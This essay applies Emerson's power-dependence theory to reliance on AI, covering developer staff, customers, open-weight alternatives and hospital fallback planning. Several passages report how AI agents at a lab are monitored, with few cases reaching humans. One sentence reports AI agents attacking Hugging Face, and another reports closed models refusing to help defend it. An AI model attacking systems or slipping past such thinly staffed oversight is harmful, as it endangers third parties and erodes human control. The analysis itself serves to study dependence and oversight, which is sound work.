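Customers seem to have the simplest way to put pressure on AI developers. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list refusing to adopt AI, and deliberately using it against its purpose, among the ways people can keep it in check. Refusal pressures a developer only in proportion to the revenue it loses. If a few thousand large firms provide most of that revenue, a boycott by ordinary subscribers would mostly hurt the developer's reputation. As AI companies sell more to other companies, ordinary users may lose some of the influence that brought GPT-4o back for six months.

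Ordinary people probably have the most influence over legal permission, because it is controlled by governments that still need votes. Washington's order in June took Fable 5 off the market within hours. But this influence depends on the government listening to its voters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that responsiveness to weaken.

### Could the staff refuse?

Employees of AI companies are in a stronger position than almost anyone else, partly because nobody can yet build a leading model without them. Their skills are also rare and rivals make them generous offers, so they depend less on their employer than most workers do.

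They may be losing some of this advantage. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at a level where AI at least collaborated, and none had reached AL5.

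These figures give a rough estimate of the company's dependence on its research staff. Suppose Anthropic values its research at 10 and almost all of the research staff walk out, leaving a few managers who could supervise the work that Claude leads but couldn't closely direct the rest. In February, the managers could have kept less than 1% of the research going, so the company's dependence on the absent staff was more than 10 × (1 − 0.01) = 9.9. In August, they could have kept 26% going, so the dependence was 10 × (1 − 0.26) = 7.4. That is a large fall for six months, but the dependence is still high.

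The 26% estimate could be much too high or too low, though the rise from almost nothing is harder to dismiss. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work has its own risk. Nobody knows whether a few managers could supervise a quarter of the research, or whether the remaining 74% includes the parts that everything else relies on.

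Supervising AI agents doesn't take many people. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automatic monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out. Another automatic system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious. A small team could review 50 cases a week, so only that team gains leverage from the job. It would have some of the power of Crozier's maintenance workers if the company needed its approval to run the agents, but very little if the agents could keep working while cases piled up.

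In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter that began with more than 1,000 signatures and soon passed 1,200. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might outrun anyone's ability to control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow that progress, but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

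The letter shows that many staff are worried, but it is weak evidence of their power over their employers. The signatories addressed their request to the government rather than the companies, and they didn't threaten to stop work. Many were company leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. When an employer supports a request, its staff have no resistance to overcome.

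The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer, a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. People who agree only that someone should prepare would struggle to agree on when to stop working.

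The letter attributed the problem to competition, which puts each company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. If that is right, one company's staff could refuse to continue and still not slow the field, because rivals would carry on. Their refusal would hurt their employer badly, which gives them leverage over it, but the employer couldn't deliver the slowdown they want.

In September a single employee, Jacob Coxon, had a more visible effect by resigning from Anthropic and accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, credits his departure with increasing public anxiety about AI. Within days Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for slower development. Both companies had already supported pacing in July, so he can't have been the only cause. His influence came from publicity rather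 than from withdrawing his labor, which Anthropic could presumably replace. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

A better test of what staff can do came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left. Investors were pressing for the same result, so the staff may not have won it alone. But they had made a specific demand that the board opposed, they had somewhere else to go, and the company would have been almost worthless without them. If AI could have kept most of OpenAI's research going that week, the board would have had much less reason to give in, and Microsoft would have had less reason to offer jobs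 to nearly the whole staff.

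## What can those who depend on AI do to reduce its leverage?

When OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023, they acted together and had jobs waiting at Microsoft. Acting together and having an alternative are two of the four ways Emerson thought a weaker party could reduce a stronger party's advantage. He called the four "balancing operations" and derived them from his definition of dependence.

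### Four balancing operations

A's power advantage over B shrinks if B's dependence falls or A's rises. Each party's dependence has two variables, so there are exactly four ways to shrink the advantage:

1. B comes to want what A provides less.
2. B finds other ways of getting it.
3. A comes to want what B provides more.
4. A loses other ways of getting it.

In the story of the playmates, B could lose interest in playing with others, make friends with C, win A over with praise, or team up with C. Emerson distinguished making friends with C from teaming up with C. If B and C become friends, each has somebody to play with when A is busy, so A has less power over them. If they team up, A has to play with both or neither. They want A's company as much as before, but A can no longer replace one with the other.

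The hospital still values its AI system at 8 and can replace 25% of that value, so its dependence on the vendor is 6. If the vendor values the hospital's business at 2 and could replace half of that value with other customers, its dependence on the hospital is 1.

| What changes | Hospital's dependence | Vendor's dependence | Vendor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| The hospital values the system at 4 instead of 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
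| The hospital can replace 75% of it instead of 25% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The vendor values the hospital's custom at 6 instead of 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| The vendor can replace none of that custom | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The sizes of these changes are invented, so the table doesn't show which operation works best. Emerson thought the one people used would depend on the circumstances. Blocking the vendor's alternatives does little here because the vendor places little value on any single hospital. If every hospital in the region bargained together, the vendor would risk losing all their business at once. If it valued that business at 9 and could replace a third of it, its dependence on the group would be 6 and its advantage would be zero.

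### Giving in until it stops hurting

People also respond to a stronger party by changing their own values so that giving in hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction, and it leaves the stronger party's advantage intact. He suspected that cost reduction was how members of low castes could come to accept their loss of freedom, and how children adopt their parents' rules.

Suppose the vendor asks to reuse patient data, and the hospital's managers, who once thought this was wrong, come to see it as normal. The dispute ends, but the hospital's dependence is still 6. If the vendor next demands a 30% price rise, the managers will be no better able to refuse.

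Cost reduction is easy to confuse with wanting the service less, since both involve a change of values. A manager who stops caring about the system has less to lose by refusing the vendor's demands, whereas a manager who stops caring about patients' privacy has less reason to refuse them but would lose just as much by doing so.

Emerson also counted efforts to make a factory more efficient as cost reduction, and he expected cost reduction in general to deepen and stabilize relations. A software firm whose AI provider raises its prices may rewrite its instructions to the model so that each task uses less computing. This cuts its bill, but instructions tuned to one model may work worse on another, so the firm may find it harder to leave its provider.

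### Using it less

Emerson thought B would probably lose interest in playing only if something blocked the other three operations. This makes sense because B escapes A's demands by giving up something enjoyable. A hospital that stopped using its AI system would likewise lose whatever the system does well.

Partial limits on AI use require less sacrifice than giving it up entirely. Some American universities have gone back to handwritten exams, which make students do some of their work without AI. Marking takes longer, and students can't practise with a tool many will use in their jobs. These limits probably don't make anyone want AI less, but they keep students' own skills available as an alternative to it.

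Customers can set partial limits only if the product allows them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents in which AI agents went wrong, found that users had almost no controls between handing over a task and shutting the agent down. Companies had the same difficulty. Microsoft capped the length of all conversations with its Bing chatbot, and the design company Figma disabled a design-generating tool for everyone. Users who regained control generally did this from outside the product, for example through a second device or an administrator.

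Being able to switch off individual functions matters for leverage as well as safety. If the hospital's vendor adds a function the hospital dislikes, and the hospital cannot switch off that function alone, it has to accept the function or lose the whole system. The vendor can then use the hospital's dependence on the whole system to impose a small unwanted change.

### Finding another supplier

The most familiar remedy is a second supplier. In a similar example from Emerson, many home builders who depend on one lender are "ready" to receive new ones. For AI customers, the second supplier may be another company that sells access to its own model, or the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

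Open-weight models are useful as a fallback only if they are good enough. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A customer who lost access to closed models that day and switched to one of these two would have gone back three to six months in performance on those tests.

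The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. Raschka relied on one index, but Epoch AI found a similar lag on another, averaging four months since January 2026. Less optimistically, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch comparison that put one Chinese model six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and warned in November that the gap could reach nine months.

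For sorting patients, a model that is six months old would probably be an adequate substitute. But the largest open-weight models are hard to run. freeCodeCamp estimates that running GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, takes about 1,490 gigabytes of memory, as much as 93 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Most hospitals would have to rent machines from a cloud company. They would still be better placed than customers of a closed model, because several cloud companies can host the same open-weight model and none of them can stop the others from offering it.

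Smaller models can do some jobs on much less hardware. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, Nvidia offers a model that transcribes calls in 40 languages on a single chip, so a bank can keep its customers' recordings in-house. An organisation can therefore reduce its dependence task by task, starting with those a small model can handle.

Price need not be an obstacle to switching models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 offers coding ability similar to that of some leading closed models for as little as a quarter of the cost. Its developer released it one day after the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. The timing helped customers looking for a replacement, but the restriction can't have prompted the model's development, which must have taken far longer than a day.

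An open-weight model can also help with tasks that closed models refuse. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked closed models to help with its defence, but their safeguards made them refuse. It used the open-weight model GLM instead, according to the Japanese trade site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Another company's model with the same restrictions would not have helped.

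### The new supplier's terms

Customers who run an open-weight model still depend on its developer for new versions, which can come with different terms. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max. @IT reports that the delay between announcing a model and releasing it for download has grown, and that the reasons have shifted from safety checks to business decisions.

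Governments can also restrict the alternatives. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and in July the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, Chinese models' share of companies' use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. This probably overstates how far companies in general have switched, because OpenRouter's customers are likely keener than most to mix suppliers. A ban would take this alternative away from the American companies that have adopted it.

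Some governments pay for alternatives. China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are open. A public model protects a country's hospitals against a foreign company's decisions if the country has the machines to run it. Apertus is much smaller than the leading models, so it would replace them only for some tasks. If a government both funds the model and runs the service, its citizens depend on the government instead of a company.

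### Why suppliers may fail together

Adding suppliers protects a customer less than it seems to if the suppliers share a weakness. Suppose two AI services are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a data centre that both rent, both will be down at once at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

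Emerson argued that what happens in one relation depends on the whole network it belongs to, even if the relations look separate. Two vendors may amount to one fallback if they share a chip maker, a cloud company or a government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about safeguards, that counting them is less informative than knowing what they depend on.

Chinese developers have relied on renting advanced chips in other Asian countries. Tighter US rules have made this harder, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had postponed releases as a result. Many people also believe that Chinese developers have trained their models on the answers of stronger American models, a method called distillation, though several of the developers deny it. Tom's Hardware reports that American companies have strengthened their defences against this. Either the chip rules or these defences could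 slow several open-weight developers at once. DeepSeek is trying to reduce its own dependence by moving to Huawei's chips.

Models distilled from the same closed model may also share some of the same mistakes, and switching between them would not correct those mistakes. A customer could check by giving each model the same hundred difficult cases and counting how often they get the same case wrong.

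### Making the provider need its customers

A customer can become more valuable to a provider by agreeing to appear in its advertising, testing new products or supplying rare data. The customer gives up little by providing publicity, as weaker parties do when they grant status in Emerson's account. Supplying data is riskier. If the hospital's records help the vendor improve its system, the vendor values the hospital more now but may need it less once the improvement is complete.

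Providers can use the same operation on their customers, much as Emerson's groups did on valued members who might leave. A provider may give its largest customer discounts and early access to new models. The customer benefits, but if it leaves, it loses these privileges as well as the product.

Customers who buy together have more business to offer or withhold. The $1 deals for American federal agencies don't show how much bargaining power the government had, since the companies also wanted agencies to get used to their products. The government's dispute with Anthropic is a harder test of that power, and the company kept its two limits on military use. Even a very large buyer may not be able to change the terms of a company that has many other customers.

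Buyers who bargain together have more leverage when they account for a larger share of a vendor's revenue. If a vendor serves 1,000 hospitals of equal size, a group of 10 can threaten 1% of its revenue, which it might ignore, while a group of 300 can threaten 30%. But large groups are harder to hold together, because the vendor can offer a few members a private discount to leave.

Workers can combine in unions against employers, who may control the AI tools that workers use or that could replace them. In July 2025, after a strike of nearly eleven months, American video-game performers approved a contract that requires studios to get their consent before making digital replicas of them. It also lets performers suspend their consent to generating new material during a strike. This removes one of a studio's alternatives to its striking actors, which is to keep producing with replicas of their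 voices. The next strike will test the provision, and studios might then try synthetic voices that copy no union member.

### Limiting what a provider may refuse

The four operations and the two variables behind them leave out how free a supplier is to refuse. Contracts and laws mainly limit this freedom. A customer can ask for a long notice period, a promise to keep a particular model running, and the right to take away its records and the examples it used to adjust the model. Each of these limits what the supplier can threaten, even though the hospital wants the system as much as before.

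In TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, a director at the software-support company Origina argues that a contract alone cannot guarantee uninterrupted access. His company has an interest in selling resilience, but the June order supports him. A contract binds only those who sign it, so no promise to customers would have let Anthropic keep Fable running that night.

Laws can bind every provider in a market. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch to a rival and, as adopted, bans switching charges from January 2027. The Act probably covers the many AI services that run as cloud software. Customers get their data back, but providers may keep their trade secrets, so customers who switch could well lose a model that the provider has adjusted for them.

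Emerson might still have called such laws a form of combining, because he thought a group's rules were the "voice" of its members acting together against anyone who broke them. Unlike a buying group, a government can apply such a rule to companies that would lose little by ignoring any one customer. But customers then depend on the government to keep the rule, and a government issued the June order.

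### Which measures help against which loss

A measure that protects the hospital against losing a provider may do nothing if it loses AI altogether.

| Measure | Loss of one model | Loss of one provider | Loss of AI of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second closed provider | Helps | Helps, unless both share a weakness | No help |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Helps, some months behind | Helps, if the hospital can run it | No help |
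| A long notice period | Gives time to switch | Gives time, but does not bind a government | Gives little unless staff can retrain |
| Joint purchasing | Improves terms | Improves terms | No help |
| Trained staff and older methods | Help, more slowly | Help, more slowly | Help, more slowly |

A hospital could therefore have three vendors, a downloaded model and excellent contracts and still be unable to sort patients without AI. It would be vulnerable to anything that affected all its systems at once, such as a fault in the shared records software or a court order against automated sorting. It would also struggle to stop using AI if its own managers decided AI sorting was harming patients.

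### Staying able to stop

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", since an organisation can keep the legal right to switch a system off but have no workable alternative. It recommends fallback systems that do not depend on the system they replace, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. The argument is conceptual and includes no data on how well these measures work.

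Stopping a system also takes more than a switch. If the hospital's system starts ranking heart attacks too low, somebody has to notice, trace the problem to the system, and have the authority to stop it at three in the morning without cutting off the patient records. Nurses then have to take over the sorting. Extra AI suppliers can make this harder. If a second system starts automatically when the first one stops, the hospital is well protected against outages, but a manager who wants a person to do the sorting must stop both.

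Switching the system off doesn't restore the nurses' skill. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect it to, then find they lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in their own decisions. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) adds that, as with the programming students, handing over one task makes handing over the next more attractive. If the hospital waits until it needs its nurses to sort patients, they may already be out of practice.

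Rehearsals can interrupt this. The hospital could run its trial shift without the system every month, with extra staff on hand, to give nurses practice and show managers what they would lose. Ideally staff would get no warning, because a team with a week to prepare will do better than one that loses the system overnight. But a hospital can't take many such risks with real patients, so it might run surprise drills on past cases instead.

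The hospital must also decide which skills to keep. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* gives an example in which two ways of learning both leave people 68% accurate without AI, but one leaves them better at the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose the hospital's system misjudges 20 of every 100 patients, and two nurses each judge 68 of the 100 correctly. One nurse is right about 16 of the 20 patients the system misjudges, and the other is right about only 4. They would be equally useful during an outage, but the first would be much better at catching the system's mistakes. Tests of unaided skill should therefore include plenty of cases on which the system has failed.

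People who rely on AI do not all need to keep the same skills. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes "governable dependence", meaning reliance on AI that others can observe, that suits a person's role, and that leaves people with the abilities they still need. It does not specify which abilities those are. A hospital might decide that two nurses on every shift must be able to triage patients without AI and that the rest need not. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that an institution can keep such abilities only if it treats them as part of the system it maintains. It recommends recording where staff corrected the AI and where dependence had become too deep to explain in ordinary terms.

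### Who pays for a fallback that sits idle?

The main objection to these measures is their cost. Suppose the hospital would need ten more nurses to be able to sort patients by hand, at $100,000 each, or $1 million a year. If it has a 5% chance each year of losing the system for months, and that would cost it $10 million, the expected loss is only $500,000 a year, so on these figures the nurses are a bad investment.

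The calculation changes if the vendor, knowing the hospital can manage without it, has to charge less. If that saves $600,000 a year, the fallback is worth $1.1 million and just pays for itself, even if nobody ever cuts off the service. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* describes retained ability as having "option value", because it may be worth little in most circumstances and a great deal in a few. The nurses would also do other useful work between rehearsals, which lowers the cost. But the budget shows managers the nurses' salaries and not the price increase the hospital avoided.

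Competition makes this worse, because a rival hospital that skips the fallback saves $1 million every year and looks better run in most years, when nothing goes wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an organisation may recognise a risk and still go ahead because it expects its competitors to do so. Each hospital may also assume that it could hire experienced nurses from elsewhere in an emergency, but this won't work if all the hospitals have cut their staff.

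A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of reducing dependence on AI. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, EU financial firms must keep tested plans for leaving outside technology suppliers that support their critical functions. But a bank could meet this requirement with a plan to switch AI providers, which would leave it just as dependent on AI. To reduce that dependence, regulators would have to require a tested way of working without AI, and banks that compete with firms outside the EU would object to the extra cost.

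Regulators could limit that cost by applying the stricter rule only where a few days without AI would endanger lives or leave people without money. A hospital's emergency department and a benefits office would have to keep enough trained people, but a marketing department would not.
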